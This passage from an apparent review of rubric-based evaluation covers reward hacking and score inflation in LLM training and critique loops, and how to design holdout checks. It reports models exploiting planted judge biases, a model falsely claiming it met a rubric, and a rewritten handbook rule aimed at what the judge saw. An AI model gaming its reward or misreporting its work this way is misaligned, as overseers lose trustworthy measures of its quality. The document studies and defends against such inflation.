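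However, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) tested the method independently on another set of prompts in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. They found that late in training, scores on four benchmarks were 1.3 to 4.2 points higher than with ordinary rubric training. They also found that during chat training, the score on the conciseness criteria fell steadily while the overall rubric score rose.

The chat results held up better than the medical results, which reversed. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's and doesn't use the training rubrics, the win rate rose from 61.8 percent before training to a peak of 70.8 percent, then averaged 67.4 percent late in training. By this measure, training produced a real gain of 9 points, and overtraining erased 3.4 of them.

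### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, a judge's biases are hard to separate and true quality is unknown. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one bias at a time:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature.

The features were certain words, a friendly closing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. The inflation from the planted bias equals half the increase in the share of answers with the feature.

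The team trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets. In six of the eight runs, the model exploited the bias, so the total reward kept climbing while the ordinary rubric score fell or levelled off. The exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. The model found a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, took longest. If revision loops behave similarly, the first shortcuts to appear will be those that look most like good writing.

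Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1 once the model had learned to praise itself. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports the same habit without a planted bonus in a rubric-trained model that increasingly claimed to have met the rubric even when the requested derivation was missing.

Comparing models without the rubric did not always reveal the problem. On an instruction-following test, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, against 33.3 for the model trained without a planted bias. But on Arena-Hard, the model trained with the bonus scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may also reward the same habits.

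They also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs. It has no access to the ordinary rubric score, so it compares early and late answers, guesses at the shortcut, and searches for the step at which it spread. The best version came within 16 steps of the reference point in five runs and missed by 82 steps in the sixth. Simpler monitors that examined fixed steps one at a time found nothing in three of the six runs. Someone running a revision loop could compare first and last drafts in the same way, by counting which phrases become more common across many prompts.

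The planted bonus was large and easy to earn, so the study shows how exploitation develops, not how often it happens with an ordinary judge.

### A rubric gain that survived

Rubric training can also produce gains that hold up without the rubric. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite questions as search queries. The reward combined a measure of whether the search found passages containing the known answer with a rubric score for the query's intent, key names, specificity and form. The team derived the rubric from expert judgments on about 100 examples.

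The rewriter was tested on about 9,000 general-knowledge questions. For each one, a separate, unchanged model wrote an answer from the retrieved passages, and two judges from different model families scored it. The judges saw a reference answer but not the rubric.

| Search query | Answer found in top 3 | Answer found in top 10 | Judges' score, 3 passages | Judges' score, 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
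| Original question | 71.9% | 83.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Rewritten, trained on retrieval only | 71.9% | 82.0% | 0.743 | 0.753 |
| Rewritten, trained on retrieval and rubric | 73.6–74.0% | 83.9% | 0.755 | 0.759–0.762 |

Adding the rubric improved every measure at all three weightings the team tried, and both judges agreed on the direction. The likely reason is that the rubric graded the query, while the judges graded an answer that another model wrote later. A query that looks good doesn't improve that answer unless it finds better passages.

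The gains are small, at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. There are no judge scores for the original question, so it is unclear how much rewriting helped the final answers, if at all. With ten passages, the rewritten queries found the answer only 0.6 percentage points more often than the original questions. Bansal and colleagues also don't report how much the rubric score rose, so the share of that rise due to inflation is unknown. The design suits outputs that feed into a later step whose result can be checked, and essays and medical advice usually have no such step.

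## Revising to satisfy one rubric and scoring on another

Removing the rubric is one way to find out how much of a gain depends on it. An evaluator can also keep the checklist format but score the answers on a second rubric that the reviser was not given. If the first rubric captures what makes an answer good, fixing the faults it lists should also fix some of those listed in the second.

Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested this with edits much like those that a critique prompt produces.

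### Editing an answer to pass a generated rubric

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra answered 105 HealthBench questions, 15 from each of seven themes. Three other models, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Anthropic's Opus-5, each wrote a rubric for every question from the conversation alone. GPT-5.6-Terra then received its own answer with lists of the generated rubric items the answer had passed and failed. It had to rewrite the answer to pass every item while changing as little as possible. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the original and edited answers on HealthBench's physician-written criteria.

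This amounts to one round of critique-and-revise in which the criticism is a list of failed items. The same judge applied both rubrics, so a gain that shows up on one rubric and not on the other is specific to the rubric. The study measures how much of the improvement carries over:

transfer = (physicians' items passed after the edit − physicians' items passed before) / physicians' items failed before.

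Suppose an answer to the fever question passes 14 of the physicians' 24 items and fails the other ten. The edit makes two of the ten pass but cuts a sentence that had earned a point. The net gain is one item, against ten that had failed, so transfer is 10 percent. Skalnes and colleagues pooled these counts over all the questions.

They also had GPT-5.6-Terra edit answers to fail every generated item, and then repeated both edits with the two rubrics exchanged:

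| Edit to the answer | Rubric used for scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every generated item | Physicians' | Gained 11% of failed items with Opus-5's rubrics; no significant gain with the other two |
| Fail every generated item | Physicians' | Lost 55–70% of passed items |
| Pass every physicians' item | Generated | Significant gain only on Qwen's rubrics |
| Fail every physicians' item | Generated | Lost 40–65% of passed items |

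Editing to pass Qwen's rubrics did not improve scores on the physicians' criteria. Editing to pass DeepSeek's rubrics raised scores by about 5 percent, which could be chance.

Skalnes and colleagues then edited the original answers to change the result on one generated item at a time. When an answer had failed the item, fixing the fault did not make any of the physicians' items pass in 82 to 87 percent of cases. When an answer had passed the item, making it fail left the results on the physicians' items unchanged in only 47 to 57 percent of cases.

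The study doesn't report how many generated items the edited answers passed, so the exact inflation is unknown. If most edits worked, they corrected nearly all the failures on the generated rubric but at most 11 percent of those on the physicians' rubric. In that case, about nine-tenths or more of the measured gain would be inflation specific to the generated rubric.

### Why agreement between rubrics did not predict transfer

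Researchers usually assess a generated rubric by how closely it agrees with an expert one. Skalnes and colleagues tried several such measures on the same rubrics. In one, a model rated how similar the rubrics' items were in meaning. Others correlated the scores that the two rubrics gave to answers from eight models, or to answers written by physicians. The results lay between about 0.3 and 0.75 on scales where 1 is best, and most differences between the three generators were not significant. A developer would have concluded that all three generators wrote moderately good rubrics.

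An invented example shows how two rubrics' scores can agree even when gains on one transfer so little to the other. Suppose the physicians' list and the generated list for the fever question have ten items each and share seven. A weak answer covers two of the shared items, a better one covers five, and a strong one covers all seven. Both lists score the answers 2, 5 and 7, so their scores correlate perfectly. The strong answer still misses the three unshared items on each list. Adding the three from the generated list raises its score on that list to ten and leaves its score on the physicians' list at seven. Deleting the shared content lowers both scores.

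The real rubrics showed a milder version of this pattern. On a similarity scale from 0 to 9, generated items that the answers had already passed scored about 4.5 against the closest physicians' item, while items the answers had failed scored about 3.5. A generated rubric can therefore be used to detect when an answer loses the basics, yet be a poor guide to what to add to an answer that already has them. The theory section's distinction between selection and intervention also applies here, because a correlation across existing answers doesn't establish what happens when a reviser changes one of them.

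### Other explanations for the weak transfer

GPT-5.6-Terra is a strong model, so its answers may have had little room to improve. The transfer measure partly corrects for this by counting only the physicians' items that an answer failed, but those may be the hardest or most unusual. When Skalnes and colleagues repeated the test with other answering models, they found the same asymmetry for all except Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

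The size of the edits explains some of the asymmetry. Edits to pass a whole generated rubric changed 78 words on average, while edits to fail one changed 339 and left answers at 42 percent of their original length. Cutting more than half of an answer would lower its score on almost any medical checklist. The asymmetry remained in the single-item edits, which are a fairer comparison because they were smaller. Edits to pass an item changed 29 words, while edits to fail one changed 63 and removed only 8 percent of the length. A control that deleted the same number of words without regard to the rubric would show how much of the asymmetry comes from deletion alone.

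The instruction to change as little as possible may also have limited the gains. A reviser with more freedom might rethink the answer and correct faults that no rubric item mentions. The experiment measures the gain from passing the listed items, so an ordinary critique prompt could do better, or could do worse by adding more errors.

The physicians' rubrics may also omit good advice that the generated ones include. Skalnes and colleagues found that a physician's answer scored higher on the physicians' rubrics than a deliberately unsuitable one only about 60 percent of the time. They made the unsuitable answers by asking a model to satisfy the rubric for a different question. Either the physicians' answers were often incomplete or the rubrics are a rough measure of quality. No doctors compared the edited answers with the originals, so the edits may have helped patients in ways that the physicians'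 criteria don't cover.

### What generated rubrics leave out

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, provide separate evidence that models and people disagree about what an answer needs. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which a human preference was known. Annotators wrote two to ten yes/no items for each request without seeing the answers. Model judges then picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had generated themselves, or with the human one. The table shows how often four of the judges agreed with the human preference:

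| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges in this test did 22 to 28 points better with the human rubric than with their own. Generating more rubrics didn't help. Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57 percent however many rubrics it sampled, but reached 75 percent with two items drawn at random from the human rubric.

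One request in the benchmark reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric requires the answer to notice that the interest rate is missing and ask for it. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge rejected an answer that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3 percent. A reviser following the generated rubric would raise its score by replacing the question with an invented rate.

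Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. This is why some judges did worse than chance without a rubric, and the gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests. But a more elaborate rubric generator has not closed the gap. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that drafts five rubrics, keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's, and then repeatedly adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. Its rubrics agreed with human preferences 59.8 percent of the time, even though the test excluded pairs with nearly equal scores.

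These omissions matter when a model revises against a checklist it wrote itself. In *TICKing All the Boxes* (2024), Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues had a model turn each request into a list of yes/no questions and then revise its answer to satisfy the ones it had failed. They report that generated checklists improve both evaluation and generation. When Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of generating rubrics, Cook's method recovered 26 percent of the human items, while the others recovered between 35 and 54 percent. Of the items Cook's method generated, 74 percent matched no human item.

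These figures mean that a higher score on such a checklist is weak evidence of a better answer by human standards. They don't imply that three-quarters of the revisions were wasted, because an unmatched item may still be useful.

### Gains that carried over to another rubric

Revision guided by one rubric can raise the score on another. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, had a model infer rubrics from comments attached to particular passages of earlier drafts. The model then revised new drafts for three rounds, and the researchers counted how many more items the drafts passed on a separate reference rubric. The tasks were long pieces of expert writing in six fields:

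| Guidance for the reviser | Average gain in reference items passed |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 3.41 |
| First inferred rubric | 4.03 |
| Refined rubric | 4.30 |

About four-fifths of the largest gain thus came from revision without any rubric. In education and cybersecurity, the rubrics made almost no difference. Without the no-rubric control, a developer could easily have credited the rubric with the whole improvement. Skalnes and colleagues' transfer experiment had no such control.

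Two features of the set-up favoured transfer. The researchers had a model write deliberately poor drafts, which left many basic faults to correct. They also built the comments from the same reference rubrics that later measured the gain, so the inferred rubrics came indirectly from the evaluation, whereas the generators in the transfer experiment were given only the question.

Tkachenko and colleagues found a larger transfer when they used Rubricon's rubrics to train Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 500 others with the physicians' criteria. The trained model scored 0.739 out of 1, up 20.5 percent from the starting model's score of about 0.61. Training recovered about a third of the points that the starting model had missed, compared with 11 percent of failed items in the best case of the editing experiment.

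The two fractions aren't strictly comparable, since HealthBench gives its criteria different weights and the editing experiment counted them equally. A 9-billion-parameter model probably also had more basics to learn than GPT-5.6-Terra. Training can also build habits, such as naming warning signs, that help with many questions, while an edit affects only one answer.

Rubricon also had more information than the generators in the editing experiment, because it was given expert-written example answers, though never their rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues treated the answers as examples rather than ideal answers because they did not score highly on the physicians' criteria. Skalnes and colleagues likewise found that the criteria often did not favour what physicians wrote.

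Part of Rubricon's 20.5 percent gain may be specific to its judge, because Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite supplied both the training rewards and the final scores. When GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 re-scored the saved answers, Rubricon still led a model trained on a rival method's rubrics by about 0.03. But this comparison left out the starting model, so it can't show how much training inflated the scores, and neither can the Duel Optimizer's lead over SPO.

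### Research plans judged by people

Human experts provided the strongest check in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025). The team had a model extract research goals from published papers, along with ten rubric items for each goal, and then trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans. The model being trained saw only the goal. A frozen copy of the original Qwen3-30B graded each plan on the rubric items and checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines. Plans longer than 750 words lost points.

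Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70 percent of their judgments, and its average overall score was 7.89 out of 10, up from 7.31. The gain was uneven:

| Quality | Share of judgments favouring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
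| Likely to produce better results | 73.4% |
| Soundness of the investigation | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The experts also judged 84 percent of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. Good items can still produce overly complicated plans, because a plan can satisfy each item by adding another step. One of the guidelines covered cost and effort, but the model grading the plans applied it poorly. The grader's efficiency scores rose during training, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a held-out judge, fell.

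Goel and colleagues used Claude as a second judge to limit overfitting to the training judge. After about step 120, the training judge's overall scores kept rising but Claude's no longer rose with them, so the team chose the model from step 100. The 70 percent figure therefore describes the model before the two judges' scores diverged.

Experts also marked each plan against the rubric items, which may have influenced their overall preferences. Even so, they noticed faults that the training score didn't reflect, and the study is good evidence that some of what a model learns from a rubric is useful to people. We can't tell from it how much of the training gain was inflation, because the experts' ratings and the training rewards are on different scales.

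### Criteria that the question gives away

Hiding a rubric from the generator doesn't hide criteria that merely restate the request. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash each question with its rubric and asked which criteria could be inferred directly from the question alone. They call the share of such criteria the leakage rate:

| Dataset | Criteria inferable from the question |
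|---|---|
| PaperGym's training set | 3.7% |
| HealthBench | 11.9% |
| RubricHub Science | 17.4% |
| ResearchQA | 19.2% |
| Goel and colleagues, machine learning | 31.3% |
| Goel and colleagues, preprints from several fields | 34.1% |

One research goal in Goel and colleagues' work is to improve the documentation of software tools with a method that is fully automated and scalable. Its rubric includes the same two requirements, so a lenient judge could give a plan points for merely repeating them. But it is also legitimate to check that an answer does what the user asked. The same difficulty arose when Crucible guessed some of the assessors' nuggets.

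PaperGym reduces leakage by writing each question from a paper's goal and background. It bases the criteria on a reference answer written from the paper's methods and experiments. This makes the criteria harder to guess but could make them less fair, because a paper's method may be only one of several good ways to reach the goal, and a rubric based on it can penalise the others. A low leakage rate therefore doesn't show that the criteria are good. The rates also depend on one model's judgement of what a question reveals.

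Nor did low leakage prevent the usual side effects of optimising against a rubric. Wang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B in two stages. In the first, the model learned to write without the rubric as it would with the rubric in its prompt. In the second, it received rubric scores as rewards. They evaluated both stages on Goel and colleagues' machine-learning goals, first with those goals' own rubrics and then by having three judge models compare the plans with the untrained model's on five general qualities:

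| Measure | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Score on Goel and colleagues' rubrics (untrained model: 4.9) | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| Overall wins against the untrained model | 73.6% | 68.2% |
| Wins for novel insight | 63.2% | 80.0% |
| Wins for scientific soundness | 72.0% | 62.1% |

The second stage raised the score on rubrics another team had produced from other papers, but the model's overall win rate fell. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the decline to longer answers written to match more rubric items. They didn't compare the two trained models directly, and no people judged these plans. Still, the result suggests that a second rubric can miss a fault when both rubrics reward additions in the same way.

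## Designing an evaluation the generator has not seen

Every check described so far can miss something. A second judge may share the first one's mistakes, and a second rubric may reward the same padding. An evaluator therefore has to decide which false explanations of a gain matter most and choose checks that rule them out. The procedure has seven steps:

1. List everything that the generator and the evaluator share.
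2. Write down the claim that the evaluation has to support.
3. Choose what to hold out, such as the judge, some of the criteria or the whole rubric.
4. Generate the baseline and improved outputs, then freeze them.
5. Score both sets under every measure, with a fresh context for each judgment.
6. Put the gains on one scale and subtract them to find the parts of the inflation.
7. Report the gains, the parts and their margins of error, together with the list from step 1.

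The first three steps come before any scoring, because a developer who has already seen the scores can pick the holdout that makes the system look better than it is.

### When sharing the rubric is legitimate

The list in step 1 should cover the rubric text, the judge's instructions, the reference facts, the model, the conversation history and the test prompts. Whether a shared item is a problem depends on the claim.

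Sharing a rubric is legitimate when the rubric is itself the requirement. Suppose a hospital requires every discharge letter to list the patient's medicines, allergies and follow-up date. A model that writes these letters should see the rule, as a doctor would, and the evaluator should score the letters against it. A letter that correctly fills in every field meets the requirement, so there is no rubric-specific inflation. There can still be judge-specific inflation, because a judge may pass a letter with the wrong follow-up date. The score can support the claim that the letters are complete, but not that patients understand them better.

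The rubric must also be available for every future request. The hospital's rule meets this requirement, but HealthBench's criteria do not, because physicians wrote them separately for each dialogue.

### The two-by-two design

Comparing a revised answer with its first draft mixes the benefit of revising at all with the effect of having seen the rubric. A two-by-two design separates them. The reviser works on the same drafts twice, once with the rubric in its critique prompt and once with only a general instruction to find and fix weaknesses. A held-out judge then scores both versions on the shared rubric and on an independent one. With invented gains over the first drafts, in standard deviations:

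| Critique | Gain on the shared rubric | Gain on the independent rubric |
|---|---|---|
| With the rubric | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Without the rubric | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Advantage from seeing the rubric | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Seeing the rubric adds 0.30 on that rubric but only 0.10 on the independent one. The difference estimates the rubric-specific inflation:

(0.60 − 0.30) − (0.35 − 0.25) = 0.20.

The simpler subtraction used in earlier sections, 0.60 − 0.35, gives 0.25, which is 0.05 more than the two-by-two estimate. That 0.05 is the gap between the two rubrics for the reviser that saw neither, so exposure to the rubric can't have caused it. The independent rubric may be less sensitive to improvements of any kind, or both revisers may add length that only the shared rubric rewards. The two-by-two estimate removes this gap, but it will be too low if the blind reviser can guess many of the shared rubric's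 criteria, because that reviser's answers will then fit the shared rubric too.

Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, filled in half of such a table. They froze a small Llama model's answers to 254 HealthBench questions. For each answer, a critique produced a list of edits, and the small model carried out only those edits. An outside judge scored the results on the physicians' criteria:

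| Guidance for the critique | Gain (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 5.5 |
| Rubric written by GPT-4o | 6.7 |
| Rubric generated from retrieved medical sources | 9.2 |
| The physicians' own rubric | 15.2 |

Seeing the physicians' rubric raised scores on that same rubric by 9.7 points, but without scores on a second rubric, we can't tell how much of that gain is inflation. The generated rubrics' advantages of 1.2 and 3.7 points were measured on an independent rubric, but the study doesn't report how much the answers gained on the generated rubrics themselves. Scoring the saved answers again would provide the missing results in both cases.

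The row without a rubric shows that plain self-criticism achieves about 60 percent of the best automatic method's 9.2-point gain.

### Equal compute and equal length

A reviser that sees the rubric and one that does not should have the same resources. Each rubric generated from medical sources took six model calls, about 11,000 tokens and a web search. Plain self-criticism had none of this, so some of the rubric's 3.7-point advantage may come from the search results or the extra computation. A fairer comparison would give the reviser without the rubric the same search results and number of calls. For best-of-n selection, the matching control uses n drafts and a scorer that has not seen the rubric.

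The evaluation needs to control for length because most rubrics reward additions. The evaluator can set one word limit for both revisers, much as the research-plan experiment penalised plans over 750 words, or add a third reviser that expands each draft to the length of the rubric-guided version without seeing any criteria. If these padded answers gain nearly as much on the shared rubric as the rubric-guided ones, length explains most of the gain. Adjusting the scores for length afterwards is less reliable because some answers are longer for good reasons.

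### Choosing a holdout

| Holdout | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another judge, same rubric | Model calls | Omissions in the rubric, errors the judges share |
| Withheld criteria | Very little, if the rubric is long | Anything the whole rubric omits, fitting that spreads through overlapping criteria |
| Independently written rubric | Expert time to write and check it | Faults that both rubrics reward or ignore |
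| Model comparison without a rubric | Model calls, with each pair in both orders | The judge's own tastes |
| Human raters with the rubric | Raters' time | Omissions in the rubric |
| Human raters without the rubric | Raters' time, usually with more raters per answer | Errors that the raters lack the knowledge to spot |

Changing the judge is the easiest check to run, and the new judge should come from an unrelated model family, since related models share preferences. Agreement between two judges doesn't show that either is right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a method for clarifying a rubric's wording without human labels. On SummEval, a set of summaries with expert ratings, the clarified rubric made the judges agree more with one another, but their agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (95 percent interval −0.037 to 0.021). Rewording a rubric until the judges agree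 may only make their mistakes more alike.

The evaluator might withhold criteria by showing the reviser five of the ten fever items and scoring the answer on the other five. But criteria overlap. Skalnes and colleagues found some redundancy among 53 percent of the physicians' items that answers had passed and 29 percent of those they had failed. If one item asks for the warning signs and another asks when to call a doctor, a sentence written for the first will often satisfy the second. A random half-and-half split of ten items separates a given pair five times in nine. With three overlapping pairs, about nine splits in ten separate at least one. When a pair is separated, revising for the visible item often raises the score on the hidden one too, so the evaluator underestimates the inflation. Randomly leaving out criteria during training has a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues found that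 it slowed overfitting but didn't stop it.

The remedy is to group the items by topic and withhold whole groups. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) instead splits the tests within each behaviour. A model improves an agent's instructions by running the main test for each required behaviour, but it doesn't see the paraphrases and borderline cases, which make up 30 to 60 percent of the tests. This split can reveal that an agent has fitted the wording of the visible tests, but not that the specification left out a behaviour, because the hidden tests cover the same behaviours as the visible ones. Even a split by topic can't test for anything that the writer of the full list of items overlooked.

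A second rubric by an independent author may cover what the first one missed, but it can have faults of its own. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes nine kinds of fault, including vague wording, duplicated criteria and badly set weights. The researchers had GPT-5.5 play five expert roles and vote on which items in 48 expert-written rubrics were essential, then compared the votes with the rubrics' weights. In ten of the rubrics, the less essential items tended to carry more weight, though real specialists might disagree with some of the votes.

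One of their measures, which is easy to compute by hand, is the score of an answer that fails one essential item and meets all the others. On the ten-item fever list, an answer that lists no warning signs can still score 90 percent. Asking a model to diagnose a rubric is less dependable. When Aich and colleagues damaged sound rubrics in known ways, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right diagnosis 56.7 percent of the time and recognised only 18 percent of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

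A comparison without a rubric requires no new criteria, but it isn't automatically more accurate. *ResearchQA* (2025) had experts choose between answers to scholarly questions and tested how well model judges predicted their choices. Without a rubric, the best judge fell 12.7 percentage points short of the agreement between experts, compared with 9.6 points with a rubric.

If the budget allows, an evaluator should use two separate groups of human raters, one with the rubric and one without. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, checklists substantially improve agreement among human raters, so raters with a checklist give less noisy scores. If the gain is smaller when people apply the rubric than when the judge does, the judge was misreading it. Any further drop among people without the rubric suggests that the rubric itself inflated the gain.

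People's ratings of overall quality and their scores on separate criteria are not interchangeable. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared people and models that either judged overall quality or scored separate criteria. The test for inflation usually compares people's overall ratings with a model's scores on separate criteria. Agreement was lower for this pairing than for the reverse, in which people scored separate criteria and the model judged overall quality. The difference was clear in one of three comparisons (0.401 against 0.539) and negligible in the other two.

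### Order effects in a self-improving video system

A judge that compares two outputs may favour the one it reads first or second. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested this with four small open models on 100 pairs of answers. Showing a pair again in the same order never changed a verdict. Swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts, depending on the model. Repeating a comparison in the same order therefore does not reveal an order effect.

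*Reels-RSI* (Lin, October 2026) shows how such an effect can create an apparent improvement. It describes a program that writes code to make short explainer videos, guided by a handbook that a model rewrites. To test a rewrite, the program makes videos on the same topics with the old and new handbooks, and a judge model compares each pair three times without being told which handbook was used for which video. The new handbook has to win on four training topics and do no worse on four others.

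The first rewrite won 11 of 12 votes on the training topics and 8 of 12 on the held-out ones. Scores on a fixed rubric barely moved, so Lin ran the comparisons again. The judge chose whichever video came second 81 percent of the time, and two other judges from the same model family did so 67 and 62 percent of the time. The order had alternated, but with three votes per topic the new version came second twice. Over all the repeated votes, the result depended heavily on position:

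| Position of the new version | Votes won, training topics | Votes won, held-out topics |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| First | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

The second row is more informative because the bias there worked against the new version. Eight wins out of twelve could easily be chance (p = 0.39), and six out of twelve is an even split. Lin changed the rule so that each version counts only the votes in which it came first.

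On seven of the eight topics, the three votes with the new version first were unanimous, so repeating them added almost no information and the test amounts to only eight observations. If a new version truly won on two-thirds of topics, an evaluator would need about 70 topics for an 80 percent chance of detecting that advantage.

Lin also read all sixteen scripts and found that, across six topics, the new versions had dropped thirteen facts and added fewer than half as many. A video about the seasons no longer mentioned that Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, a fact that corrects a common misconception. The votes hadn't revealed these losses because the judge saw only still frames and a storyboard summary. One proposed handbook rule referred to the three moments in each scene that the judge's stills came from, and Lin rewrote it by hand.

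After the correction, a second rewrite won on all four training topics but only two of the four held-out ones. Lin decided not to use it, although the automatic rule had accepted it. Lin did not study viewers' preferences, so the case shows how a comparison can go wrong, but not which videos were better.

### A worked example

Suppose a team revises answers to 300 questions and measures the gains in standard deviations of the first drafts' scores:

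| Measure | Gain | Drop from the row above | Meaning of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop judge, shared rubric | 0.80 | | |
| Other judge, shared rubric | 0.60 | 0.20 | Judge-specific inflation |
| Other judge, new rubric | 0.35 | 0.25 | Rubric-specific inflation |
| Human raters, no rubric | 0.30 | 0.05 | Shared by model judges |

The three parts add up to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of the measured gain of 0.80 is inflation.

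To find the margin of error, the team subtracts the draft's score from the revised answer's score for each question. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1 under every measure, the standard error of the average gain is 1/√300, or 0.058, and the 95 percent interval is the average gain ±0.11 (1.96 standard errors).

Each part of the inflation is the difference between two gains on the same questions. If two measures' results correlate at 0.5, their difference also has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5) = 1, so each part has the same margin of ±0.11. The judge-specific and rubric-specific parts are clearly above zero, but the last 0.05 could be zero. Under the same assumptions, the 62.5 percent has a margin of about ±12 percentage points.

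Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired calculation because it removes the variation from some questions being easier than others. If each measure used a different set of 300 questions, the margin for each part would be ±0.16.

Narrowing the margin to ±0.05 takes (1.96/0.05)², or about 1,500 questions. Even then, a true difference of 0.05 would be statistically significant only about half the time. Miller's sample-size formula adds an allowance for the chance of missing a real difference. For an 80 percent chance of detection it gives

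n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.05² ≈ 3,100.

If three people rate each draft and each revised answer, 1,500 questions already require 9,000 human ratings. Most teams would do better to report that the last part is small and uncertain.

Related questions carry less information than the same number of independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. Generating several drafts and revisions per question reduces the noise from the model's randomness, but it can't replace a wider range of questions. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates clustered standard errors and sample sizes, and corrects for testing several differences at once.

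These intervals leave out the error from the choice of judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separated the sources of error in several evaluations. When three judges rated the safety of 141 answers, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the error variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7 percent. In the safety evaluation and another on political content, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small. Adding questions does not remove the error they omit.

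In Messing's study, using three judges and three versions of the prompt cut the standard error of the safety score by 49 percent, at nine times the cost. A much larger design cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only another 5 percent. But Messing was measuring average scores. When measuring a gain, a judge's leniency cancels out if it is the same for drafts and revisions, so the choice of judge may matter less here.

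### Blinded platforms and repeated use

A blinded platform such as TIRA can keep the test away from developers by running their submitted software on data they cannot see. Dietz and colleagues recommend such platforms, and the Auto-Judge track at TREC uses TIRA. The track also includes Dietz and colleagues' probes, which are systems built to exploit knowledge of a judge.

An evaluator can test a holdout judge before relying on it by deliberately giving one version of the system the loop judge's prompts and rubric, then scoring that version with both judges. If its gain is as large under the holdout judge as under the loop judge, either the holdout judge shares the loop judge's errors or the answers really are better. Human ratings of a small sample can help tell which.

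Another protection is to choose a judge that would be of little help inside the system being evaluated. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) trains a small classifier for each search topic, so none of the classifiers can serve as a general ranking system. Under the paper's guidelines, any use of a classifier inside a search system counts as training on the test set.

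Even when the test is blinded, a developer who acts on its scores gradually fits the system to the holdout. Suppose a team tries sixteen equally good versions on the 300 questions, and each measured gain has an independent standard error of 0.058. The best-scoring version will appear about 0.10 better than it is (1.77 × 0.058, by the selection formula), which is twice the 0.05 the team was trying to detect.

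In ordinary machine learning, this kind of reuse often does little harm. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and compared choosing settings on the test set with choosing them on separate data. With 30 settings to choose from, choosing on the test set inflated accuracy, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in their main analysis, the inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. The ranking of models hardly changed, as long as all of them had the same advantage.

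That result eases the concern about luck with a particular set of questions, but it doesn't extend to flaws in a judge. Fregonara and colleagues used tasks with fixed labels and adjusted only general settings such as the learning rate, whereas a critique loop can tailor its text to whatever the judge scores highly.

The amount of feedback also affects how many test questions an evaluation needs. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) starts from the Ladder, an earlier method that releases a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. With a single score, the number of questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With many criteria that users can weight as they like, it can grow with the square root. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

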